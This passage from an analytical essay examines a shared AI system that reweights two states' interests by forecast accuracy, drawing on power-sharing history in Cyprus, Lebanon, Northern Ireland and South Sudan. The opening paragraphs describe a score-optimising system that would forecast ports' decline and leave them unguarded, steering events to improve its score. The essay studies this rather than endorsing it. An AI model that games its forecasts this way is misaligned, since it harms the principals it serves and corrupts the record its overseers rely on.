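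A forecast is *performatively stable* if, once people act on it, no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score when each forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. Both port forecasts are stable. By the Brier score, the 90% forecast is also optimal, with an expected score of 0.18 compared with 0.32, because a nearly certain decline is easier to predict than an uncertain future. A system that chose its forecasts to get the best score would therefore forecast 90% and let the ports decline.

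*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, or finding patterns that already exist, from steering, or changing the world so that it fits the predictions better. A forecasting record does not show which one produced a good score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still make forecasts that no efficient test could tell apart from the true outcomes. It also asks whether such forecasts are valuable. The coastal state would benefit much more from guarded ports than from an accurate forecast of its own decline.

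Critch and Russell's rule avoids the crudest form of this mistake because it scores what each principal expected given the system's own actions. If both states gave the same probability to trade falling once the ports were unguarded, the fall would not change their relative weights. A simpler rule that scored only the forecasts "trade will fall" and "trade will hold up" would multiply the inland state's relative weight by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

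But even Critch and Russell's rule can't settle a disagreement about something the system never tries. The inland state may believe that trade would fall even if the ports were guarded. As long as the system leaves them unguarded, nothing it observes can prove the inland state wrong, and the coastal state can't regain weight on the question that matters most to it.

### What forecasts do not reveal about a group

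A group also knows things about itself that its forecasts of other events would not show. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) studied whether people who claim welfare benefits and people who don't can judge what the other group wants. They asked 987 people in the United States and 1,462 in Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on benefit claims. The AI was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims, by amounts the researchers varied. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some gave their own views, and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

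In each country, claimants were on average nearly 6 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. In Britain, claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim in future. In the American sample, where nobody was paid for accuracy, claimants' guesses were off by 4.8 points and non-claimants' by 6.4.

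Errors of this size are modest on a 100-point scale but large compared with the real gap between the groups. Non-claimants in Britain missed most of the difference they were trying to estimate. Claimants made up only a fifth of the American sample, so a designer who relied on the average answer would mostly have heard from people who would never face a wrongful rejection. The study covers only individuals' attitudes to one use of AI.

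The system keeps each principal's utility function however low that principal's weight falls, so bet-settling would not lose this kind of knowledge immediately. It could lose it later, when circumstances changed and someone had to revise the function. A board that no longer listened to the coastal state might ask the inland state what the coast needed and get a sincere but mistaken answer. The board could not detect the mistake from the inland state's excellent record on cyberattacks. If a similar asymmetry held between states, the less powerful state might even be the better judge of what both wanted.

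### When the system can forecast for itself

The practical case for rewarding groups that forecast well is that someone needs their forecasts, and AI systems now forecast well enough to weaken that case. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

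A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them ranked higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about unusual events. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison extrapolates from their earlier results.

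Past records are still useful for choosing forecasters, including artificial ones. In Wilson's comparison, the combined forecast of all 274 bots, rather than just the best ten, trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A shared system could use records to decide which models to consult about the next attack, without changing how much weight it gives to either state's interests.

The states would still have information the system lacked, such as which ports run old software or what a spy has reported. That is a reason to reward them for handing over data, but a poor reason to reward them for having held an accurate prior, since a state with a bad model of the world may have excellent data about its own networks.

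The remaining reason is the one Critch and Russell started from, that people with different beliefs may both prefer a deal that settles their bets. Good AI forecasts would remove that reason if both states trusted them. The states would then hold the same beliefs about attacks, and whatever those beliefs were, the bet would not attract both. But the coastal state may suspect that inland engineers trained the system to favour their own view, or may think that its own officials know better. The two states would then disagree about the machine's forecasts as well as about the enemy, and a contract that settled their bets would reduce the weight of whichever state had misjudged the machine.

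## Whether groups that lose influence stay in the arrangement

A state that has lost influence because its forecasts were wrong can compare what the shared system still gives it with what it could get alone. Critch lists this outside option first among the things the theorem leaves out. He proposes choosing among policies that each party expects to beat its outside option. But that test applies at signing, and a policy that passes it can still leave one state worse off a few months later than it would be alone.

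Falling influence can lead a group to stop cooperating in two ways. The group's share may fall below what it could get by leaving, if that amount has stayed the same. Or the loss of influence may also reduce what the group could get by leaving, which gives it a reason to leave early, while leaving is still worth something.

### A share that falls below the outside option

Suppose the coastal state could run its own defences and score 4 a month, compared with 6 from an even split of the shared system's spare capacity. After the first attack on a power grid, it gets no spare capacity and scores 0. It has a reason to stay, because it still thinks each attack has a three-in-four chance of hitting a port, so it expects to draw level soon and then pull ahead.

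If the coastal state values each month at 0.9 times the month before, leaving is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. By its own forecast, staying is worth about 73 when grid attacks outnumber port attacks by one, and about 43 when they outnumber them by four. It prefers to leave only when the difference reaches five and the weights are 243 to 1 against it. If it had adopted the inland state's forecast, it would leave after the first attack.

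So the overconfidence that reduces a group's weight can also keep it in the arrangement, as it kept the losing principal hopeful in the FrozenLake simulation. The risk that the group leaves may rise when it learns that it was wrong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes something similar between states. Some wars start because a state has become confident that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate, and in those cases better information makes war more likely.

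Both states know that leaving would be wasteful here. If the inland state would also score 4 alone, it could offer to split the capacity in two months out of three and keep all of it in the third. That gives the coast 4 a month on average and the inland state about 7.3. The coast can be fairly confident that this offer will last, because its threat to leave will be as strong next year as it is now.

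The inland state may not know that 4 is enough, though. The coast has a reason to exaggerate, and the inland state, expecting this, may offer too little. Powell calls this an informational problem. A low offer leaves more for the side making it but is more likely to fail, and the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal.

### A weaker position next year

The coast's threat to leave would weaken if the coast came to rely on the shared system and let its own engineers go, or if months of unguarded ports damaged its economy. The inland state's promise would then be much less credible. This is a *commitment problem*, one of the explanations for war in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides can fight even when both see a deal that is better than fighting, because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

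In this invented example, two groups divide a total of 1 in each period and value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. Either group can break away permanently, which destroys a fifth of each period's total and divides the rest in proportion to the groups' strength. If the groups are equally strong, each would then get half of 0.8, or 0.4 a period, for a total value of 4.

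One group now expects its share of the strength to fall from 0.5 to s in the next period and to stay there. Its partner can offer it the entire total today, which is worth 1. After that, suppose the partner gives it only enough to stop it leaving, 0.8s a period. Staying is then worth

1 + 0.9 × 0.8s/(1 − 0.9) = 1 + 7.2s.

Staying is worth less than the 4 the group would get by leaving now whenever its later strength, s, is below about 0.42. A group that expects its strength to fall from 0.5 to 0.4 will leave now, even if its partner offers it everything today. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each, but the partner can't be trusted to keep to it once it can demand more.

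The figure of 0.42 assumes that the partner keeps everything the two save by staying together. Powell's own condition is less strict. He considers the most that the rising side could credibly promise, which is everything above what it could get by breaking away itself. In this example, that is 1 − 0.8(1 − s), or 0.2 + 0.8s, in each later period. Staying is then worth up to 2.8 + 7.2s, and the declining group leaves only if s is below about 0.17.

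| Later strength of the declining group | Staying, if the partner later gives the minimum | Staying, if the partner later gives all it can credibly promise | Leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.24 | 6.04 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 3.88 | 5.68 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 2.44 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 1.72 | 3.52 | 4 |

Whether a group stays can thus depend as much on who will have the upper hand in later bargaining as on how far the group will decline. Perhaps unexpectedly, more patient groups are more likely to leave early. A group that values each period at 0.6 times the last, or less, will take the whole total today and never leave early. At 0.99, the first of the two thresholds rises from 0.42 to 0.49, so almost any decline is enough to make the group leave early.

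In Powell's general result, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides save by not fighting, so the speed of a decline affects whether a group stays. Suppose the group's strength falls to 0.3 for one period before it reaches 0.1. The partner can then hand over the whole total twice before the decline ends, which together with later transfers is worth about 4.17. The group stays, although a single drop to 0.1 would have made it leave.

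Settling bets changes a group's share of the spare capacity very quickly. The coast's share, for example, fell from half to nothing after one attack. Its strength would probably decline more slowly. A month without spare capacity would not necessarily ruin the coast's ability to defend itself, but a year might.

The capacity could itself be a source of strength, as high ground is for an army. Powell recounts Fearon's finding that two states bargaining over territory of this kind never fight if a small concession changes their strength only a little, even though each concession might be expected to lead to a larger demand until somebody fights. They can fight if some concession makes strength jump. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump has to be at least 0.25, which Powell thinks is not very plausible for land. It may be more plausible for software, because a state that got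 sole control of the system's encryption keys might gain that much in an afternoon.

Leaving first can also be an advantage, for instance if the first state to leave can copy the system and lock its partner out. Suppose leaving first raises a state's strength from 0.5 to 0.65. It would then get 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 a period, and no division of 1 can give both states 0.52. Each would rush to leave, even though neither was in decline. Powell treats this as the same commitment problem, because a state that waits gives the other the advantage.

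### When the policy binds both sides

All of this assumes that the partners can break the agreement. If nobody could change or leave the system after signing, a promise to split evenly forever would be credible, and both groups would sign, since 5 is more than 4. A partner whose strength later rose to 0.9 would regret having signed for 0.5 a period when it could have had 0.72 outside the system, but it could not leave.

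In that example, the binding policy makes the winner keep its promise. Under bet-settling, the same policy would prevent the coast, as the loser, from taking back the capacity it had staked, so it can enforce a ruinous bet as well as a guarantee.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes one way to build such a commitment. States would deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If this is technically and legally feasible, a state could not simply order its agents to break the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also treats AI agents as possible commitment devices and expects people to want them, but warns that they could prevent recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion easier. If the two states had defined "an attack on a port" carelessly, a fully binding system would keep applying that definition however badly it worked.

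If either state can switch the system off, the original problem returns. A state that uses the switch gets its outside option, so the policy has to be worth more than that option in every period, just as it would without the system. The partner with a strength of 0.9 would switch off a system that gave it 0.5. The declining state can foresee this, so it leaves while its strength is still 0.5. Requiring both states to agree to a shutdown would remove this weakness, but a determined state could still cut off the electricity, withhold data or attack the data centre.

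Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a harder case, in which the parties share no system. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Under what they call the "power shift problem," a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Under the "type shift problem," a sincere promise may not reflect what the country will want later, because leaders change and so do the aims of those who stay. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain.

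Patell and Guest therefore look beyond promises to *foreclosure guarantees*, which make the feared action extremely difficult or impossible. The inland state might, for example, put half of the system's hardware on coastal territory. Patell and Guest think credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that one side will gain overwhelming power. They think it is more feasible when the rivals are unsure whether this will happen, because restraint then has to reassure them only enough to prevent an attack, and only until the balance changes again. A losing principal under Critch and Russell's rule will often be unsure in this way, because it forecasts that its decline will be temporary.

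### Ethnic groups that lost power

Nobody has data on states leaving a shared AI system. The largest body of evidence on groups that lose influence over something they share concerns ethnic groups and national governments. For *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) asked nearly a hundred experts which ethnic groups worldwide had access to executive power in each year from 1946 to 2005. This produced 29,519 group-years (one group in one year). The researchers then counted how often an armed conflict with the government began in a group's name, including only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

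| Group's position | Group-years | Conflicts begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Excluded, but with regional autonomy | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Excluded and powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Excluded and discriminated against | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |

Cederman and colleagues report overall rebellion rates of 0.66% for excluded groups and 0.23% for included ones. Counting groups that held power alone or nearly alone lowers the second figure, because these groups by definition cannot rebel against the government. The rate for groups that shared power is 0.33%, half the rate for excluded groups. When the researchers left out the groups that held power alone and adjusted for income, population, group size and past conflict, excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as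 included ones.

Recent losses of status had a larger effect. Conflict was 5.3 times as likely if a group's position had worsened in the previous two years. This fits the prediction that losing influence raises the risk of conflict beyond the effect of having little influence. But even five times the rate of conflict for power-sharing partners is less than 2% a year, so most groups that lose status do not take up arms soon afterwards.

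Groups with regional autonomy had no share of central power, yet they rebelled no more often than governing partners. Control over its own networks might therefore make up for some of the coastal state's lost weight in the joint decisions. However, groups that get autonomy may differ from other excluded groups in ways the table doesn't show.

The principals in an AI system most resemble the groups that shared power, and the evidence on those groups is thin. Only 27 conflicts began among them in 8,241 group-years. Ten were attempts to secede, which the statistical model predicted badly. Of the other 17, only two came within two years of a loss of status. Both were coups, in Togo and Cameroon, that Cederman and colleagues link to formerly dominant groups. The estimate for loss of status is statistically significant, but because it rests on two coups, it is weak support for any forecast about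 partners in a joint venture.

In some of the same cases, secessions turned violent because a group feared that its coalition partners would dominate it in future. The commitment problem predicts this, since a group that expects to decline does best to leave beforehand. A variable in the data that records only past losses will not capture this fear. In other cases, a group's leaders stayed in the government while a splinter organisation that disliked the deal took up arms. Similarly, a coastal government might remain a loyal partner while its security agency quietly stopped sharing data.

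Cederman and colleagues explain their results mainly by resentment, which leaders can mobilise after a group loses power and prestige. The commitment problem can arise without resentment, because a group only has to foresee that it will lose power. The two explanations call for different remedies, since an apology or a better hearing might reduce anger but would not reassure a group that correctly expects to be weaker next year.

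Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013) later broadened the argument from office to other inequalities. In *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*, they argue that political and economic inequalities between groups create grievances that can motivate war. A companion article, *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, compares ways of predicting which countries will have civil wars. Measures of inequality between ethnic groups did much better than the usual indicators, such as ethnic diversity or income inequality among individuals. By analogy, the size of the gap between partners in a shared system would matter more than the number of partners.

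### Did the loss cause the conflict?

Governments don't exclude groups at random. A ruler may push out a group because it already looks ready to rebel, which would make exclusion seem more dangerous than it is. But a ruler may also bring the most threatening groups into the government to keep them quiet, and exclusion would then seem safer than it is.

Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016), in *Who Inherits the State?*, looked for differences in inclusion that did not depend on anyone's expectation of conflict. They used differences between British and French colonial rule that affected which groups were in government at independence. They found that inclusion reduced the risk of conflict, and by more than earlier studies had suggested. Their method works only if the two styles of rule did not affect later conflict in other ways, such as by leaving behind different armies or borders,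 and such effects are hard to rule out.

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examines the order of events in 15 major civil wars that began after the Cold War and involved excluded groups. In nine, people mobilised against their exclusion and war followed. In the other six, earlier armed conflict had produced the exclusion. Because the study covers only cases that ended in war, it can't show how often excluded groups stay peaceful, but it gives good reason not to attribute the whole statistical association between exclusion and civil war to the effect of exclusion.

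In the nine cases, the government's response also mattered. Some governments made no real concessions and used indiscriminate repression, which drove more people to support the rebels. Others mixed concessions with refusals, which helped the groups mobilise but did not reduce their demands. An inland state that restored the coast's share one month and withdrew it the next might do worse than one that consistently did either.

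This kind of reverse causation is less likely under Critch and Russell's rule, because the system lowers a state's weight for failed forecasts, whether or not the state looks likely to leave. But if the states could renegotiate, the inland state might well make concessions only to partners who could hurt it by leaving.

### Election losers and fair procedures

Most people who lose political influence lose it at an election and accept the result. Anderson, Blais and colleagues (2005) studied their reactions in *Losers' Consent*, using surveys from democracies around the world. People who had voted for losing parties tended to trust the political system less than people who had voted for winners. The gap did not appear everywhere, and its size depended on the institutions as well as the voters. Anderson and Guillory (1997) had earlier compared 11 European democracies and found that losers were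 more satisfied with democracy in power-sharing systems than in systems where the winner governed alone.

These findings concern attitudes, and an unhappy voter can't easily leave the country's political system. They suggest that a state that lost influence would think less well of the arrangement, and that it would mind the loss less if it kept some share, but they don't show at what point it would leave.

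Psychologists have asked whether a fair procedure makes a loss easier to accept. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), students worked to goals that someone else set. Some could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than did those who couldn't speak at all.

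Critch and Russell's model has no such hearing. Adding one might make the coast more willing to stay, even if it didn't improve the coast's position at all. A hearing that cannot affect the outcome increases acceptance of the system but adds little to its right to decide.

The effect of fair procedures may also be small. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reported a large number of experiments on whether people accept decisions by public authorities. Fair procedures increased acceptance, but liking the result mattered far more. A coastal state with undefended ports is unlikely to be satisfied with a good explanation of how the system calculated the state's weight.

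### Losing office and losing weight

A party that loses an election starts the next one with the vote count back at zero, but Critch and Russell's rule carries the whole record of forecasts forward. A coastal state that is behind by 27 to 1 therefore needs three more port attacks than grid attacks from then on to regain equal weight. Election losers may be patient largely because they get a fresh start. If so, their behaviour is a poor guide to how a losing principal would react.

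Excluded ethnic groups are a closer parallel to a principal with a lasting loss of influence, but they lose more than a principal would. Office brings jobs, legal protection and prestige, and a group without it may fear violence from its own government. Most of these groups also never agreed to a rule under which they could lose their place, whereas the coastal state did and may feel bound by its signature or embarrassed to complain.

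However, a rebellion destroys far more than withdrawing from a joint project does. In the example with a total of 1, suppose that breaking away destroys a twentieth of everything instead of a fifth. The declining group then leaves if its later strength will be below about 0.39, instead of 0.17, even if the stronger partner offers all it can credibly promise. The low rates of civil war therefore probably understate how often partners would leave a shared AI system, particularly if each had kept the staff and equipment to run its own.

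## How power-sharing arrangements have broken down

Individual cases show how power-sharing arrangements break down, which counts of rebellions do not. In Cyprus, the majority tried to take guarantees away from a minority, and the shared government collapsed within weeks. In Lebanon, the favoured group kept its guarantees while the population changed, and the country had a fifteen-year civil war. The designer of a shared AI system could conclude from Cyprus that a group's share should never be reduced, or from Lebanon that it should never be fixed.

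The cases in this section are evidence by analogy about how people react when someone changes the terms they signed, or refuses to change them. No government in these cases took power from a group because the group had forecast badly.

### Cyprus

Greece, Turkey and Britain settled the outline of the Cypriot constitution in 1959, a year before independence, and became its guarantors. The constitution reserved the presidency for a Greek Cypriot and the vice-presidency for a Turkish Cypriot, and let either veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots, about 18% of the population, got 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, three of the ten ministries, 30% of civil service jobs and 40% of the army. Tax laws needed a separate majority among each community's representatives, and the five largest towns were to have separate Greek and Turkish councils. The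 constitution allowed no amendment of its basic articles, even by agreement.

The two communities soon used these rules against each other. When the government was slow to give Turkish Cypriots their civil service jobs, Turkish Cypriot representatives refused to renew the tax laws. In 1961 the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, vetoed an army of mixed units because he wanted separate ones, and the president, Archbishop Makarios, gave up on having an army. A dispute over the town councils followed, and in April 1963 the constitutional court ruled against both sides. The court's neutral president resigned.

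On 30 November 1963, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished both vetoes, the separate majorities and the separate town councils, and reduced the Turkish Cypriots' share of government jobs and the security forces to their share of the population. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot leaders rejected the proposals. Both communities had armed groups ready, and fighting broke out on 21 December. Turkish Cypriots left the government, and the shared institutions never worked again. Turkish Cypriots say they left under threat, while Greek Cypriots say they left by choice. Turkey invaded in 1974, after Greece's military rulers backed a coup, and the island has had two administrations since.

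An attempt to shrink a group's share set off this collapse, though the cut in its quotas probably mattered less than the loss of its vetoes. A minority cut from 30% of the jobs to 18% would still have jobs, but without a veto it couldn't stop the next cut. The coast would have a similar reason to fear further cuts if the inland state asked it to give up its veto and some of its capacity at the same time.

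Makarios had a real grievance too, since the separate vetoes and majorities had left the government without an army and, for a time, without an income tax law. Most of the changes he wanted were to the basic articles, which could not be amended, so he had to either live with the deadlock or break the constitution.

### Lebanon

Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten agreement among the leaders of the country's religious communities. They agreed that the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. This ratio was based on the 1932 census, which had found a slight Christian majority.

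Lebanon never held another census. Muslims had more children and Christians were more likely to emigrate, so by the early 1970s most observers believed that Muslims were the majority. An official count would have strengthened their case for more seats, so avoiding one helped preserve the old power-sharing terms. Muslim leaders asked for a larger share of power, and Maronite leaders mostly refused.

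Palestinian armed groups made Lebanon their main base after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Many Muslims and leftists supported them, while Maronite parties built up militias to oppose them. The civil war began in April 1975 with fighting between Palestinians and a Maronite militia.

In February 1976 the Maronite president, Suleiman Frangieh, accepted a Syrian-backed plan for equal numbers of seats for Christians and Muslims. Many Muslims would probably have welcomed this a few years earlier. But by 1976 the leftist alliance under Kamal Jumblatt was gaining ground and wanted to abolish religious quotas, so it rejected the plan.

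The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in Lebanon's parliament after a war that had killed more than 100,000 people. It enlarged parliament from 99 seats to 108, which raised the Muslim total from 45 to 54 and kept the Christian total at 54. It also moved much of the president's power to the cabinet and strengthened the prime minister. General Michel Aoun, who headed one of two rival governments, refused to accept the agreement, and Syrian troops drove him out a year later.

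In Lebanon, then, the refusal to adjust contributed more to the breakdown. It is hard to say how much more, because the Palestinian groups, Syria and Israel all had their own reasons to fight there, and earlier parity might not have kept them out. Bormann and colleagues cite Lebanon as a country where a grand coalition failed to prevent a war.

### Why the two cases may agree

In both Cyprus and Lebanon, one group had more power than its numbers would have given it, another resented this, and there was no accepted way to revise the shares of power. Cyprus banned the amendments that a revision required, and Lebanon avoided taking a census. In Cyprus, the Greek Cypriots wanted the change, and they could try to force it through because they had the presidency and nearly four fifths of the population. In Lebanon, it was Muslims who wanted the change, and they could only ask for it until some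 of them had armed allies.

On this reading, the damage came from having no agreed procedure for changing the shares, and neither case supports a general rule for or against changing them. The timing in Lebanon supports this reading. Parity might have been enough in peacetime, but Christians accepted it in 1976, in the middle of a war, when it no longer satisfied their opponents and so achieved little.

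Another explanation is that an agreement fails once its terms no longer match what each side thinks it could win by force. Greek Cypriots may have expected to win quickly, and Jumblatt's alliance did expect to. Two cases are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and both may be true.

Critch and Russell's rule provides the procedure that the two constitutions lacked. The states agree in advance on how their weights will change, so neither has to propose a change later. This would address Makarios's complaint about deadlock. It would do little to ease a fear like the Turkish Cypriots', because a state that has agreed to the formula can still be left with no means of protecting itself.

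### Northern Ireland

In Northern Ireland, the majority had to give up power. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant and want to stay in the United Kingdom, had governed alone from 1921 until Britain took over in 1972. Britain then insisted that any new government include nationalists, who are mostly Catholic and want a united Ireland. At Sunningdale in December 1973, the unionist leader Brian Faulkner accepted a Council of Ireland, which would link Northern Ireland with the Republic. He formed a joint executive with nationalists the next month.

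Many unionists saw the council as a step toward a united Ireland. Faulkner's party rejected it, and he lost the leadership within days of taking office. In the British general election that February, unionists who opposed the agreement won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats with just over half the vote. In May, Protestant workers went on strike and cut the electricity supply, while loyalist paramilitaries set up roadblocks. Loyalists killed 39 civilians during the two weeks of the strike, most of them with bombs in the Republic. Faulkner resigned on 28 May, and the executive fell after less than five months.

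The Sunningdale Agreement broke down partly because unionists had lost their monopoly on power. But they also feared ending up in a united Ireland, and it is difficult to know which mattered more. The trouble began before unionists lost that monopoly, since half a century of refusing nationalists a share of government had helped cause the violence that the agreement was meant to end.

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up a first minister and a deputy first minister with equal powers, one unionist and one nationalist. If either resigns, the other loses office too. Most other ministries go to parties in proportion to their seats, but each community can still block the most sensitive decisions.

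Northern Ireland's power-sharing institutions have stopped working several times. Britain suspended them in 2000, and again from 2002 to 2007, during disputes about the weapons and activities of the IRA, the main republican paramilitary group. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, brought them down in 2017 over a costly heating subsidy. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) did so in 2022 over the trade rules that followed Brexit. The parties returned in February 2024. By then, Northern Ireland had gone without a working executive for about ten of the 24 years since the first one under the Good Friday Agreement took office.

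One of these breakdowns overlapped with a loss of status, though none began with a cut in anyone's guarantees. In May 2022, Sinn Féin won more seats than the DUP and gained the right to name the first minister, a post unionists had always held. The DUP stayed out of government for almost two more years. It said it objected to the trade rules, but some opponents suspected it did not want to serve under a nationalist. It eventually took the post of deputy first minister, which carries the same powers. The DUP lost a title but kept its veto, so it lost much less than the Turkish Cypriots would have under Makarios's proposals.

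Walking out was also fairly safe. When the executive stopped working, civil servants and the British government kept schools and hospitals open, and most people did not have to fear a return to large-scale violence. This probably made the parties more willing to walk out and less likely to do lasting harm when they did. If two states shared an AI system and appointed a third party to run it during their disputes, they might also walk out more readily and do less lasting harm.

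### South Sudan

South Sudan's Riek Machar has lost his place in government three times. At independence in 2011, he became vice-president under Salva Kiir. Kiir belongs to the Dinka, the country's largest ethnic group, and Machar to the Nuer, the second largest. They shared power through an informal bargain within the ruling party. In July 2013, Kiir dismissed Machar, who was preparing to challenge him for the leadership, along with the entire cabinet. Civil war broke out that December.

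South Sudan's 2015 peace agreement made Riek Machar first vice-president and gave his movement a third of the national ministries. He returned to the capital with some of his troops in April 2016. In July, fighting broke out there between his forces and those of President Salva Kiir, and Machar fled. Kiir then gave the post to Taban Deng Gai, who had been the movement's chief negotiator. The movement formally kept its share of power, but most of Machar's forces stayed loyal to him and the war spread.

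In 2018 the two leaders tried again, with an agreement that gave Machar's movement nine of 35 ministries and 128 of 550 seats in parliament. allAfrica's *Credible Elections Are No Longer Possible in South Sudan* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, describes how the agreement broke down. In March 2025, a mostly Nuer militia attacked a military base. The government accused Machar of organising the attack, and Kiir put him under house arrest. Kiir then replaced Machar's allies in the government with members of a friendly splinter faction of the same movement. In July 2026 he amended the agreement without the other signatories' consent, dropping the requirements for a census and a new constitution before elections. Machar's wing has joined another armed group in attacks on government forces.

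Machar's trial reached its 125th hearing in late October, and he rejects the charges as political (allAfrica, *Riek Machar dénonce un «procès politique» et rejette les accusations*, 2026). In early December the presiding judge told the security agencies not to keep the public out of the courtroom (Diarra, *South Sudan Judge Warns Security Forces*, 2026). South Sudan's first elections since independence are due later in December. The African Union supports them, although South Africa's president warns of major obstacles (Fabricius, *Ramaphosa acknowledges ‘tremendous work’ ahead as AU supports South Sudan elections*, 2026). *New obstacles arise on road to first post-independence elections* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) suggests that only a scaled-down vote may be possible.

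Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the view that taking away a group's share of power causes conflict, though even here the order of events varies. The 2013 dismissals came before the war, but in 2016 and 2025 violence came before Kiir removed Machar, so those removals were partly a response to fighting as well as a cause of more.

Kiir also showed that a guaranteed share is worth little if the other side can choose who holds it. The inland state could keep a coastal seat on the system's board but give it to a coastal official who depended on inland support. The contract would therefore need to specify who appoints each representative as well as how many each state gets.

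### Two arrangements that lasted

Studying only the failures can't show why power-sharing arrangements fail, because the ones that last may have the same features. Belgium is a useful comparison. Since 1970 its constitution has required equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with a possible exception for the prime minister, although French-speakers are about 40% of the population. The most sensitive laws need a majority in each language group and two thirds of the votes overall.

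| Arrangement | Favoured group | Its guaranteed share | Its share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, 1960 | Turkish Cypriots | 30% of the House | About 18% |
| Lebanon, 1943 | Christians | 55% of parliament | About half in 1932, probably a minority by 1975 |
| Lebanon, 1989 | Christians | 50% of parliament | Probably a minority |
| Belgium, 1970 | French-speakers | 50% of the cabinet | About 40% |

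A power-sharing arrangement can survive giving a group more power than its numbers justify. Refusing to count each group's members does not by itself make an arrangement fail either. Belgium held its last language census in 1947 and abolished such censuses in 1961, after bitter arguments about the results. But it still counts people, and every ten years it redistributes lower-house seats by population. If Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region, grows faster than the rest of the country, it gains seats, but French-speakers keep half of the cabinet and their power to block special laws.

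Each language group also has a reason to respect guarantees for minorities. Dutch-speakers are the majority in the country but a minority in Brussels, where they have reserved seats of their own. The coastal and inland states could create a similar balance if each needed the other's protection in a different part of the system.

Guaranteed shares make government in Belgium slow, and after the 2010 election its parties took 541 days to form one. Belgium is also rich and has no ethnic militias. Bormann and colleagues point out that it has had no armed conflict since 1945, so its rules have never had to restrain groups that were recently at war. Belgium shows that guaranteed shares can survive a changing population, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented the breakdown in Lebanon.

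A rarer case is Switzerland, where a party lost part of its share of power but stayed in government. Parliament elects the seven members of the government, and Bormann and colleagues note that the constitution does not require a grand coalition. From 1959, an informal formula gave two seats each to three parties, including the Christian Democrats, and one to the Swiss People's Party. By 2003, the People's Party was winning about 27% of the vote and the Christian Democrats only about 14%. Parliament gave one of the Christian Democrats' two seats to the People's Party, and the Christian Democrats remained in government with the other.

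Four years later, parliament made much the same manoeuvre as Kiir, replacing the People's Party's most prominent minister with a more moderate member whom the party had not nominated. The party went into opposition, but it could still challenge the government's laws in referendums, and it returned to government a year later with a minister of its own choice. It could wait because losing its chosen representative did not put anyone's life or liberty in danger.

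The 2003 change is the closest of these cases to a rule that ties influence to a public record. The similarity is limited because the Christian Democrats kept a seat, while Critch and Russell's rule guarantees no minimum influence.

### What comparisons across countries have found

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998, and found evidence that peace lasts longer when a settlement shares more kinds of power. In a companion study, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) found that the prospects for peace were significantly better where the parties fully carried out their promises to share military power.

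Neither finding proves that the guarantees made peace last. Leaders who sincerely want peace may be more willing to sign long agreements and to keep them, so peace might have lasted without the guarantees.

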